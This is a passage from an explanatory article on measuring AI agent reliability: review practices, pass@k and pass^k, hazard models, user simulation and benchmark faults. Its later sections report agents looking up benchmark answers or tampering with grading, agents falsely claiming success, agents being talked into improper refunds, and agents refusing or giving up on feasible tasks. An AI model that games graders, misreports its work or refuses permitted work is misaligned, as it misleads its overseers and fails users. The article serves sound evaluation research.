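| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
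| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. An approval without comment can follow a careful reading of a good patch, so these figures don't prove carelessness. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss many defects and the long-term cost of maintaining the code. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so results may differ at other companies.

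Reviewers' own accounts are better evidence that they approve some work too readily. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and surveyed 2,590. Among respondents, 35% said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to at least half the time. Since developers began writing code with AI, this had become more frequent for 47% and less frequent for 19%. Most also found review more draining than before. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp" pull requests.

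Another interviewee described an AI-written patch that fixed the intended problem but broke how nearly everyone viewed their email. The team noticed only after merging it. Such patches are hard to review because they may pass the tests and look correct to anyone who doesn't know the rest of the system.

Automated review didn't clearly help developers keep up with the volume of code. Survey respondents who used AI to review code found keeping up slightly harder than those who didn't, possibly because people with more to review were more likely to seek help from AI. Most said AI had made their reviews better and faster, but 46% worried at least half the time that they hadn't reviewed the code enough themselves after relying on it. Only about 9% of those invited took the survey, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

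Agents may not have caused the decline in review. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) studied 669 developers in 103 projects before and after they adopted coding agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened in comparison projects with no visible agent activity. Some developers in those projects may have used AI tools that left no record, which would weaken the comparison.

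All this evidence comes from code review. A person who approves refunds has much less to read per request but may see hundreds of similar requests a day, nearly all of them correct. The shop could measure its reviewers' attention by occasionally adding test requests with the wrong item and counting how many they approve. The harness would have to block payment on these requests even if a reviewer approved them.

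### Targeting review by risk

A common reply to the shortage of reviewers is that people don't need to review everything and can concentrate on work that is likely to be wrong or would do serious harm if it were. Newman and colleagues found that 36% of respondents had started assessing the risk of pull requests, or were doing so more, to decide how much attention to give each one.

Using risk to choose which actions to review can catch many more errors than choosing at random. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 refunds a day, 40 of them wrong, and staff can review 100. A random 100 would contain about 4 of the wrong refunds. If a risk rule instead selects 100 that contain 20 of them, reviewers could stop five times as many. The other 20 would still go through, among the 900 unreviewed refunds.

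Such a rule needs a way to estimate risk before the review. The possible harm is often easy to judge, since a $2,000 refund can cost the shop more than a $40 one, and a change to payment code matters more than one to a help page. The likelihood of an error is harder to judge. Reviewers used to rely partly on the code author's track record, but several people Newman and colleagues interviewed said this no longer works when they can't tell how closely the author has checked the AI's code.

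*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) looked for other signals in 6,774 agent-written pull requests that maintainers had merged. The odds that one would later need a fix were 1.62 times those for human-written pull requests in the same projects. But at the time of merging, the agent-written ones that later needed a fix looked almost the same as the rest. The clearest signal was the number of commits (saved sets of changes) in the pull request.

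Code authors can supply some of the missing information. Roy (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners. They were more willing to review AI-written code if it had a limited scope, a rationale based on the project and evidence of validation beyond the automatic tests. They also wanted to know who would be responsible for the code after the merge. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, the strategy respondents most often rated among the most helpful was expecting authors to review their own work before submitting it. Neither survey measured whether these practices reduce the number of errors reviewers miss.

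A plausible risk rule can miss the refund agent's mistake. If the shop reviews only refunds above $100, no one will check the $65 toaster refund. A better rule for this mistake would flag any refund where the customer's message names a different item from the one in the call. Code can't interpret every complaint, but it can find "kettle" in the message and "toaster" in `item_id`, and leave the decision to a reviewer. Messages that name no item could go to a reviewer too.

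The shop also has to keep checking some of the refunds its rule doesn't flag. Otherwise, it would never learn about the mistakes the rule misses. In the example above, 20 of the 900 unflagged refunds are wrong, or 2.2%. If staff used 20 of their 100 daily reviews for a random sample of these refunds, they would find only about two wrong ones in five days. The shop would need several weeks of samples for a useful estimate of the error rate, and would have to give up a fifth of its targeted reviews during that time.

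## Repeated trials and the arithmetic of reliability

A check covers only one trial, and an agent that succeeds at a task once may fail the next time. To measure its reliability, a developer needs several trials of each task and a sound way to summarise the results.

### Why trials differ

Trials differ partly because the software running a model usually samples each token at random. An early difference can change the rest of an agent's trial, because the model generates each new token based on the text so far. A different word can lead to a different tool call, which returns a different result. Customers also phrase the same request in different ways, and a tool may time out in one trial but not in another.

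Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how freely the software samples. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token. Trials still differ because computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding can depend on how a server groups the requests it is processing. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks.

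*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) used 60,000 trials on SWE-bench Verified to measure how much scores vary between repeated runs. It tested three models with two harnesses, at temperature zero and at each model's usual setting, and ran all 500 tasks ten times for each combination. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination, and temperature zero did not reduce the variation. Two trials of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of the transcript.

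In one pair of trials at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Django's Paginator class. Its first 93 tokens were the same in both trials. In one trial it then wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class", searched a single file and put the method in the wrong place. In the other it wrote "Let me check the Django source code", searched the whole directory and solved the task.

### pass@k and pass^k

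Two measures summarise repeated trials. pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* trials of a task succeeds. pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the probability that all *k* succeed. If each trial succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k = *p*^*k*.

An agent with a 75% chance of success per trial has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three trials, but only about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three.

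Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that customers expect to work every time. Using pass@k also requires a way to tell which trial succeeded. A coding agent can write five patches and submit one that passes the tests, but the refund agent can't issue five refunds and then choose among them.

A developer doesn't know *p* and has to estimate both measures from *n* trials with *c* successes:

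pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and it is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The formulas give the share of all possible groups of *k* trials that contain at least one success (pass@*k*) or only successes (pass^*k*). Suppose the refund agent handles the kettle order correctly in 7 of 10 trials. Of the 120 possible groups of three trials, 35 contain only successes, so pass^3 is about 29%. One group contains only failures, so pass@3 is about 99%.

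Cubing the observed success rate is simpler, but it gives 0.7³, or 34%, instead of 29%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the result of this shortcut is too high on average because it can count the same successful trial more than once.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose the refund agent succeeds 90% of the time on a single-item return and 50% of the time on an order with several past refunds, for an average of 70%. Pass^3 is 0.9³, or 73%, for the simple return and 0.5³, or 12.5%, for the complicated order. The mean of these two pass^3 values is about 43%, which is higher than the 34% obtained by cubing the average success rate.

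Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. If three customers arrive, each equally likely to have either kind of request, the agent has a 34% chance of serving all three correctly. If the shop instead picks one of the two requests at random and has the agent handle it three times, the chance that it succeeds every time is 43%. Pass^k measures repeated success on the same task, so a developer should calculate it for each task before averaging.

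When success rates vary between tasks, the mean pass^k is higher than the average success rate raised to the power *k*, and the mean pass@k is lower than the average would imply. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) suggests using the gap between the measured and implied values to detect hidden variation. The gap is large in Bjarnason and colleagues' results. The table compares their figures for two coding models with what the same average would give if every task were equally hard.

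| Model | One trial | pass@5 | pass@5 if tasks were equally hard | pass^5 | pass^5 if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 87.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99.4% | 49.1% | 10.3% |

Both models solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. Retrying therefore helps much less, and repeated success is much more common, than one would predict from their average success rates.

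The best-known example of inconsistency comes from τ-bench (2024), where GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks in a single trial, but succeeded in all eight trials on only about 25%. Newer models still fail often on harder business tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 20 trials of each of 507 tasks in areas such as banking and insurance. The highest average success rates were 66.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.4% for GPT-5.4.

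Milletarì and Kundu used the same tasks to compare a Qwen model before and after extra training. The average success rate rose in all five business areas, and pass^5 and pass^20 also rose, but pass@20 hardly changed. The training seems to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve occasionally, without enabling it to solve many new ones.

### What a flawless demonstration shows

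Suppose an agent succeeds in all five trials of a demonstration. If its true failure rate is *f*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *f* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Trials, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
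| 300 | 1% |

An agent that fails 30% of the time would pass all five trials of a demonstration about one time in six. The usual formula for a standard error, which estimates how far a result is likely to be from the true value, gives zero when every trial succeeds. Milletarì and Kundu warn that this zero doesn't prove that the agent never fails.

The limits also hold only if the trials are independent and the tasks are like those the agent will face. If the presenter chose tasks that had worked in rehearsal, even fifty successes would be little evidence that the agent can do other tasks.

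### Repeated trials are not extra tasks

Fifty successes on fifty different orders are better evidence than fifty successes on the kettle order, which show only that the agent can handle that order. Statisticians call trials of the same task a cluster, because they share the task's difficulty. For *M* tasks with *N* trials each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average success rate (the square of its standard error) as

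(variance of the true success rates between tasks) ÷ *M* + (average of *p*(1 − *p*)) ÷ (*M* × *N*).

More trials per task reduce only the part after the plus sign. More tasks reduce both parts.

Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 trials each and found an average success rate of 48%. Treating the 400 trials as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, or a 95% margin of about ±5. Accounting for the grouping of trials by task gave a standard error of 7.3 points, or a margin of about ±14. The larger margin is right for predicting performance on new tasks of the same kind. For performance on those 20 tasks alone, the standard error was 2.0 points.

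To compare two versions of an agent, a developer should run both on the same tasks and calculate the difference for each task. In the retail part of the Qwen comparison, the average rose from 64.0% to 67.9%, and each figure had a standard error of about 4 points. If the two averages had come from separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.9 points, and a gain of 3.9 points could easily be chance. With paired tasks, the standard error of the difference was only 0.8 points, because both versions did well on the easy tasks and badly on the hard ones, and subtracting task by task removes that shared variation.

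The 0.8 seems to cover only random variation between trials on these 98 tasks, since that alone would produce an error about that large. A prediction for new tasks should also allow for how much the gain varies from task to task. The trained version did better on 45 tasks, worse on 16 and the same on 37, so the improvement probably isn't limited to a few tasks.

Detecting a small improvement takes many trials, even on a fixed set of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that, with typical variation, a developer would have to run SWE-bench Verified about nine times with each version of an agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 times with each to have the same chance of detecting a 1-point improvement.

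### Errors over many steps

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. Suppose each step succeeds 95% of the time and any error ruins the task. The agent completes a ten-step task with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and a twenty-step task with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To complete 90% of twenty-step tasks, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. But agents often recover. For example, if the refund agent mistypes an order number, the tool returns an error and the agent can try again. An agent that repaired half of its errors would complete about 60% of twenty-step tasks instead of 36%.

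An error can also make later ones more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which earlier errors raised the later error rate of models that did not reason before answering. Qwen3 stayed fairly accurate even at turn 100 with its reasoning mode on.

### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the idea of compounding errors to data from METR, which had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software. METR measured each task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

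Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. With a 50% horizon of *h*, the probability of completing a task of length *t* is then

*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*).

In Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks. The model also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is 0.32 times its 50% horizon, and that its 99% horizon is about one seventieth of its 50% horizon. Ord's explanation was that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

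The model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. But Ord judged the fit by eye and called for a formal comparison. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) later fitted both kinds of curve to mathematical programming problems. The two curves ranked models similarly and gave roughly similar horizons.

The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is weaker evidence. METR's original report, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard predicts about three times shorter, a ratio of 0.32. But the estimates are noisy. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original 50% and 80% horizons of 59 and 15 minutes give a ratio of 0.25, below the prediction, while the figures METR reported in March 2026, about 55 and 20 minutes, give 0.36,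 above it.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant hazard. Another researcher had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull curve, to METR's data:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*κ*),

where *s* sets the time scale and *κ* determines whether the hazard falls (*κ* below 1), stays constant (*κ* = 1) or rises (*κ* above 1). The estimates were around 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. METR's curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull curve, but the two disagree about high reliability. The Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at one twentieth of the length that METR's curve gives.

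Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such curves can't establish that the hazard falls within a task, because they can decline in the same way when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure in each minute, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. In the first minute, the agent's average failure rate is 5.5%. After an hour, nearly all the trials that haven't failed are on easy tasks, so the average has fallen to about 1%, although the hazard never changed within any task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

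Repeated trials can help separate the two explanations. If tasks differ greatly in difficulty, two trials of the same task will tend to succeed or fail together. Zhao used this pattern to reanalyse two public releases of METR's data. When Zhao compared trials run at different times, the estimates suggested a rising hazard for all five leading models in the older release and three of five in the newer one. But when Zhao limited the newer release to tasks that people had timed and compared all trials of those tasks, none of ten leading models showed a clear rise.

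The method also assumes that the early steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short task. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 87% of trials when the task had 24 steps, but in only 72% when it had 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. An effect like this would make the hazard appear to rise even if it were constant within each task. The experiment didn't use agent tasks, so the size of the effect in METR's data is unknown.

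Researchers therefore do not yet know whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls during a task. A developer who needs 99% reliability on long tasks has to measure it on tasks of that length, which takes about 300 trials without a failure. Zhao's experiment also suggests a way to make long tasks easier. When Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rate returned to about the level of a short task. Splitting an agent's work like this requires checking the intermediate result.

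### Consistency, robustness and predictability

Repeating an identical task doesn't show how an agent copes when the wording or the tools change. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) defined twelve measures of reliability, using ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 165 research and file-handling tasks in GAIA and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

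| Property | How they tested it | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five trials of each task, comparing results, actions and costs | Results varied between trials for all models |
| Robustness to wording | Five rewordings of each task with the same meaning | Differed greatly between models |
| Robustness to faults and changes | Tool failures with 20% probability; renamed fields and changed formats | High for most models |
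| Predictability | Agents rated their confidence after each task | Stated confidence now closer to actual success rates, but still poor at separating successes from failures on GAIA |

Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of results by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the agent's observed success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Because an agent that fails every trial also scores 1, the score is useful only alongside the success rate. With few trials, the score also tends to overstate consistency. Over five trials, an agent with a true success rate of 50% would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

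The robustness score is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. Surprisingly, many models handled broken tools better than reworded requests, though the tests covered only a few kinds of fault.

Overall reliability, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench over the two years and hardly at all on GAIA, even though the models became much more accurate. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task. These results come from two benchmarks with one harness each, and a different harness could change them.

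Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare but serious failure. They used a model to check the τ-bench transcripts for broken rules, and the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The newest models broke fewer rules, and most violations were not severe.

The shop could run similar tests on the kettle order. It could reword the customer's message in five ways, make the payment tool time out in some trials, and rename `item_id` in the order record. After running several trials under each condition, it could compare success rates and see which change causes the most wrong refunds.

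## Why good evaluation results fail to carry over to production

An evaluation score predicts how well an agent will do with real users only if the score reflects what the agent can do and production resembles the test. The score is a weaker predictor when the agent has memorised solutions, the tests are faulty, there are few trials, or the tests pass work that a maintainer would reject. An evaluation without those problems can still mislead if its tasks, users, tools or harness differ from those in production. As a result, some agents do worse in production than their scores suggest, and others do better.

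### Chosen tasks and chosen runs

A presenter can record several attempts at a demonstration and show only a successful one. If the refund agent succeeds in 40% of its attempts at a difficult return, a presenter who records five attempts has a 92% chance of getting at least one success (pass@5), while a customer, who gets only one attempt, has a 40% chance.

The presenter of a demonstration also chooses the request. Interviewed in *Why AI Agents Fail in Production and How to Build Reliable Ones* (Chaney, 2026), the engineer Suman Debnath contrasts two requests to a scheduling agent. In a demonstration, the user asks for a meeting at 3 p.m. A real user might ask for one next week, but not on Tuesday, so the agent has to compare several calendars and allow for time zones. This example is an illustration, not a measurement, but *The GenAI Divide* (MIT NANDA, 2025) reports a similar experience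 from a buyer. A chief information officer whose company had seen dozens of demonstrations in a year said that "maybe one or two are genuinely useful".

Developers also choose the tasks in an evaluation, and they favour tasks whose results code can check. When Yao and colleagues wrote τ-bench, they settled in advance every choice that could affect the final database. This made the grading fair but also removed much of the vagueness of real customers' requests.

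The choice of tasks can also hide a model's improvement. Anthropic reports that Qodo, a company that makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo's tests gave the model a single attempt at each coding problem and did not measure its gains on longer, more complex work. Qodo then built a new evaluation for agents that showed these gains.

### Simulated and real users

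In most evaluations of customer-service agents, a language model plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared these simulated customers with people playing the same role. They recruited 451 people online, gave them the written instructions for τ-bench's 165 shop and airline tasks, and had them talk to an agent that used GPT-5.2. They also ran the same agent on the same tasks with each of 31 models as the customer.

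The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time, though luck may have raised that figure a little because it is the highest of many. The agent did worse with four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following the task instructions.

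The simulated customers were easier to serve. The table compares people with GPT-4o in the customer's role.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Software counted these features by matching words and patterns, so the figures are approximate. Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, while people gave less and left the agent to ask for the rest. For example, a real customer with a broken kettle might write only that "it" arrived broken, whereas a simulated one would probably name the item and the order in the first message. The evaluation would therefore rarely test whether the agent asks which item the customer means.

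More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. Zhou and colleagues also rewrote the prompt for GPT-5 mini to make it behave more like the people in the study. Some features of its behaviour became more humanlike, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

After each conversation, the participants judged whether the agent had succeeded. They rated as fully successful 67% of the conversations that passed τ-bench's automatic grading and 71% of those that failed it. The grades were therefore almost unrelated to whether the customer was satisfied. Zhou and colleagues blame the rigid comparison of databases. But the participants saw only the conversation, so a false promise of a refund would probably have satisfied them. Some of the disagreement must also come from faulty tasks in this version of τ-bench.

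An earlier experiment found that tests with simulated customers both overestimated and underestimated an agent's success with people, depending on the task. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested an agent running GPT-4o, a much older model, on 18 shop tasks. They sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had always failed, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Each level had only three tasks and 15 simulated runs, so chance could explain part of both differences, particularly for the hardest tasks, which the researchers had put in that level because every run failed.

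The choice of simulator also changed the score. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed the simulator between two versions of an agent could mistake this 8.9-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

A single average also hides differences between customers. In the same study, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people over 55, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 participants in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. Differences between young adults in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were smaller and not statistically significant.

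The participants in both studies played roles, with a written goal and no money at stake. Real customers may be less patient and less clear about what they want, so the gap in production could be larger. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people attempt a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking of agents holds.

### Tools, data and later changes

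The test copy of a system usually has cleaner records, fewer restrictions and less traffic than the live one. In the shop's test database, every customer might have paid with a single card. A live order might be split between a card and a gift card, and the agent's live account might lack permission to refund the gift card portion. The test payment tool might reply at once, while the live one times out during the holiday season.

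Benchmark results show that such conditions can decide whether an agent succeeds. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from many evaluations. In some, errors in using tools accounted for at least half of the failed tasks, and adding a missing tool often improved performance by more than 10%. On web-browsing tasks, pop-ups and CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors) still held agents back as their other abilities improved. When a time limit cut attempts short, slightly more efficient agents scored much higher. How often these problems occur in production depends on the live system.

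Heavy load can also make failures happen together. Anthropic warns that when several trials run short of the same resource, such as memory, their failures are no longer independent. In production, a slow payment system would likewise affect every refund that hour. A 2% average failure rate could then mean a few bad hours a month instead of scattered errors, and an evaluation that runs one trial at a time would not reveal this.

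Websites also change after a test. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer. Of its 46 tasks in the Chrome browser, 13 no longer worked because websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions. This lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points, although its ability stayed the same. The changes often broke the checks, which looked for particular elements on a page. An agent that relied on those elements in production would fail in the same way.

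Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the test environment when a benchmark is released. Freezing keeps scores comparable over time, but live websites continue to change, so the test gradually becomes less like production. A developer needs to update the test copy now and then and rerun the old version of the agent on it, so that they don't mistake a score change caused by the update for a change in the agent.

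The model can change too. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that further training by the provider can make a model perform worse in open-source harnesses. A team that switches its agent to the provider's newest model should repeat its evaluation in its own harness, even if the provider reports higher scores.

### How the harness changes the score

In *VerifierBench*, moving a model to a different harness changed its score by as much as 27 points. The two scores are for different agents, so a developer who puts the model into a third harness can't assume that either score will apply.

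A faulty benchmark or a restrictive harness can make a capable model look weak. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research by running its code. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. One of the company's researchers then found that the grading rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved random variation that made the original result impossible to reproduce exactly. After corrections and a move to a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

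Kirgis and colleagues say that overly strict grading caused a 17% underestimate. If they mean percentage points, grading accounts for about a third of the 53-point rise, and the harness and other corrections account for the rest. Faulty grading has no effect on users, so correcting it changes only what the developer knows. But a restrictive harness would also limit the agent in production, so a company that deployed Opus 4.5 in the original harness could not expect 95%.

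Anthropic describes another fault that penalised good behaviour. Some of METR's tasks told agents to reach a stated score, but the grading required them to exceed it. Claude models that stopped at the stated score failed, while models that ignored it did better. A developer who chose a model by these results might have picked one that follows instructions less closely.

Anthropic advises evaluating an agent that works roughly as the production agent does. For the shop, this means using the same model, prompt, tool descriptions, time limits and number of retries. If the live agent has to stop after 20 tool calls, the test agent should too.

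### Passing a grader without doing the task

A grader checks for signs of success, such as an unchanged database or a passing test. An agent can produce those signs without doing the work, either by accident or by finding an easier way to pass. Scores earned this way don't carry over to production, where the user needs the work itself.

The simplest example is an agent that does nothing, which passes any task where the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. Such tasks make up 38% of τ-bench's original airline set, and Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed them all. It scored 38%, compared with 35% for an agent running GPT-4o, although it could not look up a booking or apply a rule. It would score only 6% on the shop tasks.

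Developers can find this problem by running a do-nothing agent on their own tasks. If the refund agent's evaluation had 20 orders that deserve a refund and 10 that don't, and checked only the refund table, a do-nothing agent would pass the 10 and score 33%. A real agent's score of 40% would then be much less impressive than it looked. Requiring the agent to tell the customer why it refused a refund would remove most of the passes that the agent didn't earn.

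Zhu and colleagues turned this and other known faults into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which they published in 2025. It has three parts:

- Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. The checklist asks developers to clear old data between tasks, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, and prove that each task has a solution.
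- Outcome validity means that a pass shows real success. Developers should accept every correct final state, look for changes outside the task, and measure how well a model judge agrees with people.
- Reporting covers what readers need to interpret a score, including its statistical uncertainty, known faults and comparison with simple baselines.

They then applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity, and none met every reporting criterion. In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of the jobs. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 points because its tests varied too little. WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, overstated performance by at most 5.2 points.

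The audit covered ten popular benchmarks with public code, so it doesn't show how common such faults are in benchmarks generally, and maintainers may have fixed some of them since. The size of the scoring errors is more useful than the number of faults, because a benchmark can fail an item on the checklist and still give nearly the right score, as WebArena did. Applying the checklist also helped repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in web applications, reducing its overestimate by 33 points.

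More recently, Kirgis and colleagues listed documented cases in which agents looked up a benchmark's answers or interfered with its grading. Developers can't tell such a pass from a legitimate one by the final score, but they often can by reading the transcript.

### What transcripts add to a score

Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody should trust an agent's score until someone has analysed the transcripts. To show why, they examined trials in which agents based on 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, attempted τ-bench's 50 airline tasks.

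The researchers first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They used these tasks to write instructions for two model judges, which read each transcript and decided whether the agent's work was correct without seeing the official grade. The researchers then checked each task by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

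Removing the faulty tasks nearly doubled the agents' average pass^5, from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies that agents succeeded in all five attempts on only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks. Because the search began with tasks that agents failed, it was more likely to find faults that lower scores than faults that raise them. The 40.0% may be somewhat too high as a result, but the manual checks make it unlikely that this bias explains most of the rise.

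The same 50 tasks can thus fail good agents and pass one that does nothing. These errors don't usefully cancel out, because the faulty tasks most lower the scores of agents that handle difficult requests correctly, while the tasks that require no action most raise the scores of passive agents.

The transcripts also revealed a weakness that was not visible in the scores. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to give an improper credit, refund or upgrade about four times as often. Both models are old and 13 tasks is a small sample, but the difference could be costly in production, because real customers are likely to press harder once they learn that an agent sometimes gives in.

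The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, also reads transcripts as part of its evaluations. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes an early study of nine models on 71 hacking challenges. It produced 6,390 transcripts, or ten for each model on each challenge, and many were as long as a novel. The institute found several causes of failure that a pass rate would hide:

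- One agent refused to do the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's filter for forbidden uses in 30%.
- Several agents often gave up on difficult tasks. In about 30% of their messages, they wrote that the task was impossible with the information they had.
- The harness told agents to call a tool on every turn, but two of them did so less than half the time.

A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. The institute measures dangerous abilities, so counting refusals as inability could make a model seem safer than it is. For a company, the distinction matters because a better prompt might help an agent that gives up early but wouldn't help one that lacks the skill.

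Kirgis and colleagues argue that this reading would still be necessary with better benchmarks, because designers can't foresee every shortcut, particularly as tasks get longer. They also argue that how an agent succeeded matters even if users care only about the result, because an evaluation exists to predict future results, and a success that depended on a quirk of the test may not happen again.

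The cost and accuracy of the analysis are more serious concerns, because few developers can read thousands of transcripts and model judges make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading existing transcripts costs less than running more trials, and that finding one kind of behaviour in a finished transcript is easier than doing the task. The second claim doesn't always hold. In Advani's tests, no model judge was good at spotting false success, even with the whole transcript. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing a judge's labels with human labels on transcripts not used to write the judge's instructions.

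*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) advises analysts to decide first what they want to know, for example whether an agent can solve a challenge or whether the evaluation worked as intended. The shop could begin with the second question by reading every failed trial from one round of tests and a sample of the successes. Anthropic similarly doesn't take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts.

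### Where the popular failure figures come from

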